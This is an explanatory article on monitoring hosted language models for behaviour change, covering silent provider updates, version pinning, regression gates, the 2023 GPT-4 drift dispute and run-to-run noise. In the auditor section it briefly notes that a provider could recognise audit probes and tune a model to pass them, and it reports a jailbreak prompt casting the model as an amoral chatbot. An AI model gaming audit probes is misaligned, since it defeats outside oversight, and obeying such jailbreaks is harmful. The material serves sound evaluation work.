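# Monitoring Deployed AI Models for Changes in Behaviour, and Building the Checks into Software Delivery

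## What can change in a deployed model, and where checks fit in software delivery

Behaviour monitoring means checking whether a released AI model still gives the same kind of output for the same kind of input. Large language models are the main case today. These programs are trained on huge amounts of text and build an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers run such models on their own servers. Other companies build products that send each request to an endpoint, the network address where a provider serves one named model, and get an answer back.

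An outside software library carries a version number, and a team can test a new version before adopting it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li argue in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) that hosted models break this arrangement, because a provider can change the weights, the safety rules or the serving systems while the endpoint stays the same. Dawson points out in *Your Cloud AI SLA Tells You Less Than You Think* (2026) that the usual uptime guarantee covers whether the service responds, not whether it responds as it did last week.

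### What determines the output

A model's name is a label for a whole service, and several parts of that service shape each answer.

- Weights are the numbers that training sets and that hold what the model has learned. On 13 January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved the name gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, from a version dated October 2025 to one dated December 2025. Customers who used the undated name got a different model without editing anything.
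- The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. A shop that adds "answer in two sentences" to its system prompt will get shorter answers, and may lose the safety warnings that used to come at the end of the long ones.
- Sampling settings govern how the model picks its tokens. Temperature, for example, controls how often it picks a less probable one. Recent models have a related setting, reasoning effort, for how much working-out precedes the answer. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with this set to "none" by default, where GPT-5 had defaulted to "medium", so a team that switched models and left the setting alone changed two things at once.
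- Retrieved documents and tools supply facts that the weights lack. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gives the case of a model that returns outdated regulatory information because its document index is stale. When the team refreshes the index the answers will change, though the model has not.
- Serving software and hardware turn a request into something the model can process and carry the answer back. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. It had released both models only three days earlier, so any customer who recorded a baseline (the behaviour against which to compare later results) in those three days recorded the faulty version.
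- User inputs change with the season, the news and the customer base. A tax assistant gets more questions about penalties in the week after a filing deadline.

### Behaviour change, input drift and policy drift

A behaviour change is a lasting difference in the outputs a deployed model gives to the same kind of input. The difference has to last because a model's answers and scores vary somewhat from run to run even when nobody has changed anything. Input drift is a change in what users send, and it can shift a model's average results even when the model is unchanged.

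A little arithmetic shows how easily one passes for the other. Suppose a health chatbot refuses 40% of questions about drug doses and 1% of everything else. If dose questions make up 5% of traffic, the overall refusal rate is 2.95%. If a flu outbreak raises their share to 15%, the overall rate becomes 6.85%. The dashboard shows refusals more than doubling, and the model is the same. In general the overall rate is

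$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of requests in category $k$ and $r_k$ is the model's rate within that category. Input drift moves the $w_k$ and a behaviour change moves the $r_k$, so the obvious remedy is to track each category separately. That remedy is imperfect, since the dose questions in an outbreak may themselves be harder than the ones before it. Probes, which are fixed test inputs sent to the live model on a schedule, hold the input constant, at the price of covering only what someone thought to include.

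Policy drift is a change in what a deployed model refuses, answers or qualifies, measured against either its operator's stated rules or its own earlier behaviour. The two measurements can give different results because the rules also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision on 18 August 2026 of the Model Spec, the company's document of intended model behaviour, which among other things clarified how assistants should handle false premises. A model that gave identical answers on 17 and 19 August could have followed the rules on the first date and broken them on the second. Measuring policy drift therefore requires dated copies of both the rules and the outputs.

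Terms vary across the literature. Bajaj treats silent provider updates and shifts in user input as separate sub-classes of "model drift", while Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine-learning systems, uses "concept drift" for significant changes in the input data. "Policy" is the most confusing term. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, a policy is the rule that maps situations to actions, so a "corrupted policy" in that literature means a badly trained model. From here on, "policy drift" refers only to changes in what a model will say, refuse or hedge.

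### One change, from edit to rollback

Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) is the set of automated steps that test and release each software change. Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant on a hosted model, and a developer who finds its answers too long rewrites part of the system prompt.

The developer submits the edit to version control, a system that keeps every earlier version on record, and a colleague reviews it. The submission also starts the pipeline, which first runs ordinary software tests to check that the program still builds and that its functions return the right values. To test the model's answers, the team needs a regression suite, a stored set of prompts with rules for judging the replies. A regression is a change that makes the system worse at something it did acceptably before. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*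 (2026) proposes a compact, frozen suite drawn from factual, policy, privacy and bias tests and from failures the team has already met. Under the judging rules, a reply can be reworded and still pass, but it fails if it contains a new factual error or a weakened refusal.

A single answer is a poor test of a model. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) compared older and newer OpenAI models on the same inputs and found that 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy improved, at least one previously correct prediction almost always became wrong. Because a test that failed on every such change would block almost every release, Ma, Yang and Kästner recommend scoring groups of similar cases and failing the test only when a group's score moves past a threshold.

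The scores go to a gate, a check that the change must pass before it moves on. Chishti and colleagues sketch one for a coding assistant: more than 95% of database tasks must pass their tests, every output in JSON (a data format that other programs read) must be valid, and the security tests must find no violations. Separate limits prevent a gain in one category from hiding a loss in another. These thresholds are guesses, and Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set the ones in their own trial by intuition. Requiring 100% from a system with some randomness will eventually raise a false alarm.

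The next step is a canary release, which sends a small share of live traffic to the new version while the rest, the control, stays on the old one. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version that fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of traffic causes 1% of all requests to fail. Such a small increase is hard to see on an overall graph, so engineers plot errors by version. Google also warns against replacing the old version outright and comparing results before and after, because anything else that changed in the meantime can affect the comparison.

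Google's example relies on error codes and response times, but the support assistant is harder to check because a wrong or rude answer returns the same success code as a good one. The team needs a grader, a model or program that labels outputs as acceptable or not. The team also needs to run the canary long enough to catch rare faults. At 10,000 requests a day, a 5% canary handles 500, so a fault that affects one answer in a thousand will appear about once every two days.

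If the canary release shows no problems, the team releases the new prompt to all users and relies on monitoring from then on. Google Cloud advises teams to track summary statistics of the incoming data along with the model's live performance, and to send notifications or roll back to an earlier version when the values differ from what they expect. Rolling back is simple in this case because the old system prompt is still in version control.

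### Changes that start outside the pipeline

All of that starts when a developer submits a change. When the provider changes the model, the company's developers submit nothing, so no tests run and no gate applies. If the provider rolls out the new version in stages, the company can't control who gets it first. Monitoring is the only stage left, and the company may be unable to roll back because it never held the old version.

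Ma and colleagues had five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, label comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four differently worded prompts and two data sets. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 comparisons between an older model and a newer one. Most of those comparisons involve a change of name that a customer would notice, so 47 in 80 is not an estimate of how often silent updates do harm. The March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo did share a name, and two customers with the same task could have drawn opposite conclusions about that update. On one data set, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples.

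Chishti and colleagues report a smaller change, with weaker evidence. Database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. They ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand, through a web interface. They also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance explains the result about as well.

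The fix is to let other events start the pipeline. Google Cloud lists triggers for retraining a model, including a schedule, a drop in performance and a shift in the input data, and the same triggers can start a test run. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* adds a change of provider or model version, but this trigger works only if somebody knows about the change. A nightly run doesn't require that knowledge, but it still happens after users have the new version. A gate can no longer block that version, so the company has to make repairs such as rewording its prompts or switching to a fallback model.

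### What pinning a version promises

Pinning means requesting a fixed version of a model by its full identifier instead of by an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version. Its main benefit is that most provider changes take effect only when the team edits a line in a configuration file. That edit goes through the tests, the gate and the canary like any other, and the old version remains available for rollback.

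Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to not changing the weights or configuration of an existing model ID and to releasing any update under a new ID. Customers cannot tell from the name whether an ID is a fixed version or an alias. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its IDs with the 4.6 generation. Google's *Gemini models* used weaker wording as of September 2025, describing stable versions as ones that "usually don't change" and warning that Google could replace an experimental model with another without notice.

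Even the stronger promise does not cover the whole service. Anthropic notes that the request router, the safety classifiers (models that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic can change while the model ID stays the same. It says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends regular evaluations as well as pinned versions.

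It is hard to tell from outside how much changes behind a pinned model name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt and settings, and recorded the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI attached to each response. A version of GPT-4o dated May 2024 returned the fewest different fingerprints, 37, while a version of GPT-4.1 dated April 2025 returned 163. A customer therefore cannot use the fingerprint to confirm that today's service is the one tested last month, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated. The counts do not show that the answers changed. OpenAI describes the fingerprint as identifying the backend configuration but has not published its precise meaning, and some of the variety may come from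 interchangeable servers.

Pinned versions also expire. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down two research models, including their dated versions from June 2025, three months later. Testing tools can also be retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the company's evaluation platform, so teams that kept their regression suites there had to move them.

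### What three observers can see

| | Provider | Company building on the model | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and serving systems | Full view | Release notes and response metadata | Release notes and response metadata |
| The product's system prompt and documents | Whatever text passes through its servers | Full view | Only what the company shares |
| Users' requests | Across customers, within privacy limits | Its own product's | None, only its own test inputs |
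| Standard for failure | General quality and safety | What the product needs | The rule or claim under audit |

Of the three, only the provider knows what changed and when, but it cannot anticipate every product's needs. Chishti and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.5 wrap its output in an extra layer of data on one of their formatting tasks. A provider could reasonably consider that harmless, but it would break an application that expects the plain format.

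The company can tell that its product got worse but often cannot tell why, since new weights, revised safety rules, a serving fault and ordinary randomness can all look alike in the output. It has also lost some ways of investigating. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature or return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens, which can reveal a small shift before the wording changes. Many failures are also discovered late. Bajaj classified 36 publicly documented incidents and rated 53% of them silent, meaning that people found them only through audits, complaints or manual review, weeks or months afterwards. The figure is rough, since the collection is small and includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting scandal, which did not involve a language model.

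An auditor has the least information about whether a model has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an auditor who certifies a model before release and later wants to know whether the public is using the same system. The model's name is not enough to tell, and since providers sometimes serve different configurations to different regions or accounts, the auditor's own access may not match the public's. The auditor can repeat the whole audit on a schedule or treat every later version as uncertified. Ristea and Mavroudis propose two alternatives. A provider could run the model on protected hardware that signs each answer with proof of the configuration that produced it, but this requires the provider's cooperation and equipment that hardly exists yet at commercial scale. Or the auditor could send probes and compare the answers over time. This needs no permission, but it gives a probability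 instead of proof, and a provider that recognised the probes could tune the model to pass them.

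## GPT-4 in March and June 2023: a reported decline and the dispute over it

By the summer of 2023, many regular users of ChatGPT believed that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, was getting worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it. On 18 July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, posted *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a paper that seemed to support the users. They had given the March and June versions of the model the same questions. In one test, the March version correctly labelled 97.6% of a set of prime numbers and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. The figures were accurate but were poor evidence that the model had lost mathematical ability.

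### Design and results

OpenAI offered developers dated versions, or snapshots, of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023. Chen and colleagues sent all four snapshots the same prompts, with no added system prompt and the temperature set to 0.1 to keep random variation low. The first version of the paper covered four tasks: prime numbers, sensitive questions, code and visual puzzles. The changelog of *LLM Drifts*, the public repository for their data, lists four more tasks on 1 August and a wider set of questions for one of the original tasks. The results below come from the revised paper.

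| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, accuracy | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions, share answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Code, share accepted exactly as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
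| Code, share accepted after removing non-code text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

GPT-3.5 improved on both maths tasks while GPT-4 fell, so even the raw scores don't describe a general decline.

Besides a main score for each task, the team recorded the length of each reply and the mismatch rate, which is how often two versions gave different final answers to the same prompt. The mismatch rate reveals changes that cancel out in an average. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between March and June, yet 27.9% of its answers changed.

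To measure policy drift, the team asked 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly and labelled every reply by hand. GPT-4 refused more of them in June than in March and gave less explanation, with its average reply shrinking from over 600 characters to about 140. It also resisted a popular jailbreak prompt, which asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, more often. On 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, its response rate dropped from 97.6% to 22.1%, because the June version tended to reply that it had no personal opinions. Whether any of this is a regression depends on the operator's rules. A company that used GPT-4 to simulate survey respondents would have lost most of its data, but one worried about a chatbot with political views would probably have welcomed the update.

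Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on the opinion survey, which partly shows how much of the reported change could be chance. The two March runs differed on 2.8% of answers and the two June runs on 7.0%, compared with 27% between the March and June versions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls these reruns the closest published counterpart of his own null test, an A/A test that compares two samples from one unchanged model. Chen and colleagues give no such rate for the other tasks. The fall in GPT-4's answers to sensitive questions, from 21 to 5, is hard to attribute to chance, but GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 is a difference of only six questions and could more easily be chance. In *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one contributor objected to scoring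 each prime number on a single run and suggested 20 runs per number, with credit for 15 or more correct answers.

### The prime-number test

A typical prompt asked whether 17077 is a prime number and told the model to think step by step before answering "[Yes]" or "[No]". In the first version of the paper all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. A model could get full marks without looking at the number. Suppose one version always answers "prime" and the next always answers "not prime":

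| Test set | Always "prime" | Always "not prime" | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 100% | 0% | Total collapse |
| 500 composites | 0% | 100% | Total success |
| 500 of each | 50% | 50% | None |

Neither version knows anything about primes. The test set alone decides whether the update looks like a disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, suspected that something like this had happened. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always classified them as prime and the June version almost always classified them as composite, while GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. They concluded that all four snapshots were guessing and equally bad at the task.

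Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and the reported fall became 84.0% to 51.1%. That is still a large drop, and it seems to contradict the claim that every version was guessing. The overall score is the average of two accuracies:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{prime}} + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{composite}}$$

If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, an overall score of 84.0% means that it got 70.4% of the composites right. It therefore classified 97.6% of primes and 29.6% of composites as prime, a gap of 68 points. The June version classified 2.4% of primes and 0.2% of composites as prime. On these numbers, the March version distinguished primes from composites fairly well and the June version hardly at all.

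The two teams chose different composites, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that checked only the last digit, calling these numbers composite and all others prime, would get all the primes and about 67% of the composites right. Its overall score would be about 84%, the same as the March version's. That score is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 really tested for primality, though the match doesn't prove that it used this shortcut. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so checking the last digit would not have identified their composites.

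The written reasoning is harder to judge. The average reply fell from 638 characters in the March version to 3.9 in the June version, about the length of "[No]", so the June version was skipping the steps the prompt asked for. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change but thought it made little difference, because the March version often listed the possible divisors and rejected them all without dividing. Chen and colleagues read eight March replies chosen at random and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct.

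Their appendix has examples that support both sides. For 2647, the reply gives a quotient to three decimal places for every prime from 7 to 47, with one error. That is close to what the Princeton pair said would be clear evidence of reasoning. For 4323, the reply has "with a remainder" after every division, including those by 3 and 11, which both divide 4323 exactly. The March version seems to have done the arithmetic for some numbers and produced text that only looked like arithmetic for others.

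The revision added a better test, which asked the models to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1. In March, GPT-4 scored 83.6% with step-by-step prompting and 27.0% without it. In June the two scores were 35.2% and 32.0%, and GPT-4 usually answered that the interval held one happy number. No fixed answer could have scored near 83.6%, so the written steps did improve GPT-4's accuracy in March. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about default answers, which they made only about the prime-number test, doesn't explain this drop.

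### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor's broader argument might still explain it. They distinguish a model's capabilities, or what it can do, from its behaviour, or what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which it learns from a vast amount of text. Companies then fine-tune it, which is much cheaper and which they repeat regularly, to shape how it responds, including which requests it refuses. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it. One would therefore expect behaviour to shift between snapshots while capability stays roughly the same, and they found nothing in the paper that contradicted this.

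On this account, the June version could still do the happy-number sums but no longer wrote out its working when told to. That is plausible, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave this explanation in an October 2023 talk, saying that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability. The direct test would be to find a prompt that makes the June snapshot write out its steps and see whether its accuracy returns. Neither the paper nor the reply reports such a test, so there was no good evidence that GPT-4 had lost a capability and only indirect evidence that it had kept it. The cause of the change is also uncertain. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that fine-tuning data with fewer primes might have flipped the default answer. Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University thought a push for safer answers might have had side effects.

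The coding task is a clearer example because the missing test has been run for it. The team took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site that marks programs automatically, and asked for "the code only". GPT-4's share of accepted programs fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code so that it would display neatly in a chat window, and LeetCode's judge can't run a program that contains them. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the newer model was losing points for trying to be more helpful. In a recount of the released data, reported in the forum thread, the judge accepted 26 of the 50 March programs and 5 of the June ones. With the marks removed, it accepted 35 of the June programs. Chen and colleagues included the same comparison in their revision.

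The same replies thus show a fall of 42 points or a rise of 18, depending on whether the marks are stripped before scoring. The June version was probably better for a person who copies code out of a chat window, but it did not work for a program that runs the reply directly, even though the prompt had explicitly asked for code alone. A team can distinguish the two problems with a regression suite that records scores both before and after stripping. If only the first score drops, a line of code that strips the marks will fix it, while a drop in the second would mean that the programs themselves had got worse.

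Chen and colleagues proposed that a weaker tendency to follow instructions caused many of the changes, and they tested this separately. The largest drop was again partly a matter of format. When told to answer yes or no inside square brackets, GPT-4 was scored as complying 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version did use the brackets, but it was marked as failing because it capitalised the word inside them. Other results are harder to dismiss. When the prompt told GPT-4 not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", the share of replies that obeyed fell from 74% to 19%. On three simple formatting instructions given one at a time, however, its scores changed by only 1 to 4 points. They fell clearly only when a prompt combined two of the instructions, by 24 points in one case. The evidence is more consistent with a change in how GPT-4 handled certain instructions than with a general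 failure to follow them.

### What survived, and what the study could not show

The revision kept the main claim, that the behaviour of a model service can change substantially in a few months. Price's notice *Journal Article* (2024) records its publication in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. The prime-number result also stayed prominent. The fall from 84% is the first example in the abstract of a workshop version, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*. But the researchers did not argue that GPT-4 was worse overall. Zou told Scientific American that this was very hard to say, and told Fortune (2023) that the main message was the need to monitor models continuously. Zaharia confirmed that they were not accusing OpenAI of degrading the model on purpose.

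The two sides agreed on the practical consequences. Developers find working prompts by trial and error, and an update can break them. As Narayanan and Kapoor put it, a frustrated user gets little comfort from hearing that the capability still exists. The revised paper also describes a case in which the update helped. The team connected GPT-4 to LangChain, a popular software framework, and had it look up answers to multi-step questions on Wikipedia. The March version scored 1.2% and the June version 37.8%. The application's output in March was a very poor guide to what GPT-4 knew. In one example, the model had correctly found that two people were both Democrats, but LangChain returned an error message because the reply wasn't in the format the software required.

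OpenAI announced the change to GPT-4 in advance, though the dispute often gave the impression that the company had made it in secret. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced the June versions on 13 June, two weeks before the undated names gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo were due to switch to them. Developers could keep the March version by requesting gpt-4-0314. On 20 July, two days after the paper appeared, OpenAI added that performance might get worse on some tasks and that it let customers pin a version for this reason. It also promised not to change a pinned model in ways that affected its outputs.

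Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI openly sold as different. They wrote that it was opaque when and how the models changed. OpenAI did not publish what it had done in training, but the date of the change was public. The results show what could happen to a customer who used the undated model name and missed the announcement. They are not evidence that a pinned model changed silently, which later studies investigated by sending probes to live endpoints. Nobody can now repeat the original comparison through OpenAI's service, because OpenAI set 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0314. Readers can now check only the saved replies in the *LLM Drifts* repository.

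## How much scores move when nothing has changed

On 30 September 2026, Verne, a software consultancy, ran one model on the same 150 maths problems ten times without changing anything. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. As Arnob (2026) explains in *LLM regression testing*, this was an A/A test, so any difference between the runs is noise. A team that tested once before and once after an update could have seen a 4.7-point change even if the update had no effect.

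### Verne's A/A test

Verne used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, at temperature 0.7. All requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosting companies, to a single host, because hosts can run the same model on different hardware or at different numerical precision. The problems came from GSM8K, a public set of school-level word problems, and a program marked an answer right only if its number exactly matched the correct one.

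Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the scores differed by at least 3 points in 10 of those pairs (22%). A rule that treats a 3-point gap as a real change would have raised a false alarm on each. In the order Arnob lists the runs, four of those gaps would have looked like a loss and six like an improvement. The ten scores have a standard deviation of 1.66 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.34 points (1.66 × √2). If such differences are normally distributed, about 20% should be at least 3 points, which is close to the 22% observed.

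Arnob then compared the runs problem by problem with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference per problem is larger than the scatter of those differences would explain. The test flagged none of the 45 pairs, but paired tests can still raise false alarms. At the usual 5% level, one would raise about two in 45 independent comparisons. These 45 carry much less information than independent comparisons would, because they all reuse the same ten runs.

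The experiment deliberately left out several kinds of noise. All ten runs used one host on one day, so they can't show how scores vary from week to week. Exact marking ruled out inconsistent grading. The problems were short and easy, and the model is small and two years old. The 4.7-point figure therefore doesn't carry over to other tests, and each team has to measure its own noise.

Arnob also estimates the smallest change such a test can reliably detect: 8.15 points with one run of 150 problems, 3.6 with five repeats, and 1.4 with 500 problems and ten repeats. These figures shrink with the square root of the total number of answers, which is correct only if all the noise comes from the model's own randomness. A real update helps on some problems and hurts on others, and repeating the same problems doesn't average out that variation. The last two figures are therefore probably too low for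 claims about maths problems in general.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Some of the randomness is deliberate. At each step a language model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the serving software picks a token with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at $T = 1$, lowering the temperature to 0.7 makes them 64% and 36%, and as $T$ approaches 0 the software always picks the first. In Verne's test, five runs at temperature 0 stayed within 0.67 points of each other, which is a single problem.

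In theory that range should have been zero, and scores from other hosted models vary much more. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports accuracy differences of up to 15% across ten runs of five hosted models, all set to be deterministic. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe sending GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025. The log probabilities it returned kept fluctuating around their averages.

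The clearest explanation is Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of adding matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Contrary to a common theory of why the order varies, Thinking Machines Lab found that a graphics processor (GPU) running a language model does not add up the results from its parallel cores in whatever order they finish. The same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

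A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is small, the software may split one long sum across several cores so that none are idle. When it is large, each core may do a whole sum by itself. The numbers for the same request are therefore added in a different order at different times, and the user cannot see or control the batch size.

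The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one hardware setup. Under another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature 0 the software picks the most probable token, so the two answers split at that word, and every later token depends on which word was picked.

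Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the team rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix makes the model slower. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. Only the server's operator can install the fix, and it makes results identical only between GPUs of the same type. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method for getting identical results across types.

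How much a score moves when only the hardware or batch size changes depends on the test. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24, a maths competition, was 9.15 points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation for the same model and 16-bit format was 1.04 points.

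### Agents

An agent works in many steps, running commands and reading the results, so one early difference can change everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by the same model, at temperature 0, to add a function to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens matched. Then one attempt continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked inside a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

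Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two agent programs at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software. Within a single setup, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread, and it sometimes changed the result. One model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. A team that sets the temperature to 0 to get steadier tests may be testing a different system from the one its users get. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of noise, a team needs about 9 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change, and 36 to detect a 1-point change.

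Scores from identical runs can vary by more than the differences people want to measure. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a working program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. For a typical pairing, the standard deviation across identical runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, while the averages of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095. A larger model they tried next was better by 0.0091 on average, more than seven standard errors from zero, so the improvement was real. Yet comparing one run of each model would have favoured the smaller one 28% of the time.

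Large differences in score are still visible despite this noise. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up software, ran three rounds. The leading agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, and came first every time because the runner-up never scored above 32.1%. Only agents with similar scores swapped places. A team can detect a collapse in performance with a few runs, but needs many to detect a slow decline.

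### Graders

When a model does the grading, its inconsistency adds to the noise. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had several models judge the same material three times. On MT-Bench, a set of chat conversations, the most reliable model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three complete reruns of an agent gave standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6, while grading one fixed set of transcripts three times gave 0.95 and 0.79. Three runs give only rough estimates, but the grader alone seems to move the score nearly as much as rerunning everything.

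Repeated grading reduces this scatter but doesn't correct a grader that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that sampling temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, but hardly changed each judge's average severity. A constant bias matters less for monitoring than for marking essays, because it largely cancels out when the same grader scores both the old and new outputs.

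Grader error doesn't cancel out when two scores are compared if the grader changed between them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at temperature 1, but different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. A team that uses a hosted model as its grader can therefore mistake an update to the grader for a change in the monitored model. The team can tell the two apart by storing old outputs and grading them again.

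### Standard errors

A test also contains only some of the questions it could have contained, and another equally good set would have given another score. If a model has a true accuracy of $p$ and the test has $N$ independent questions, the standard error of the score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For Verne's test, with an average score of 83.9% on 150 problems, this gives 3.0 points. The ten runs had a standard deviation of only 1.66 points because they all used the same problems. Rerunning a test measures how much the model's answers to the same question vary, which Wang (2025) calls prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. It doesn't measure data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The total variance is the sum of the variances from these two sources, so on these figures prediction noise made up about 30% of the total variance in Verne's test (1.66²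 ÷ 3.0²).

Which kind of noise matters depends on the claim. If a company wants to know whether a model still answers its 150 probes as before, it need only consider prediction noise, because the probes stay fixed. To claim that customers now get worse answers, the company must account for both kinds, because customers ask questions that aren't among the probes.

Suppose a model scores 90% on 500 questions and, after an update, 88%. The standard errors are 1.34 and 1.45 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

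$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{500} + \frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{500}} \approx 0.0198$$

or 1.98 points. The 2-point drop is about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly 31% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the true change runs from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 1.9.

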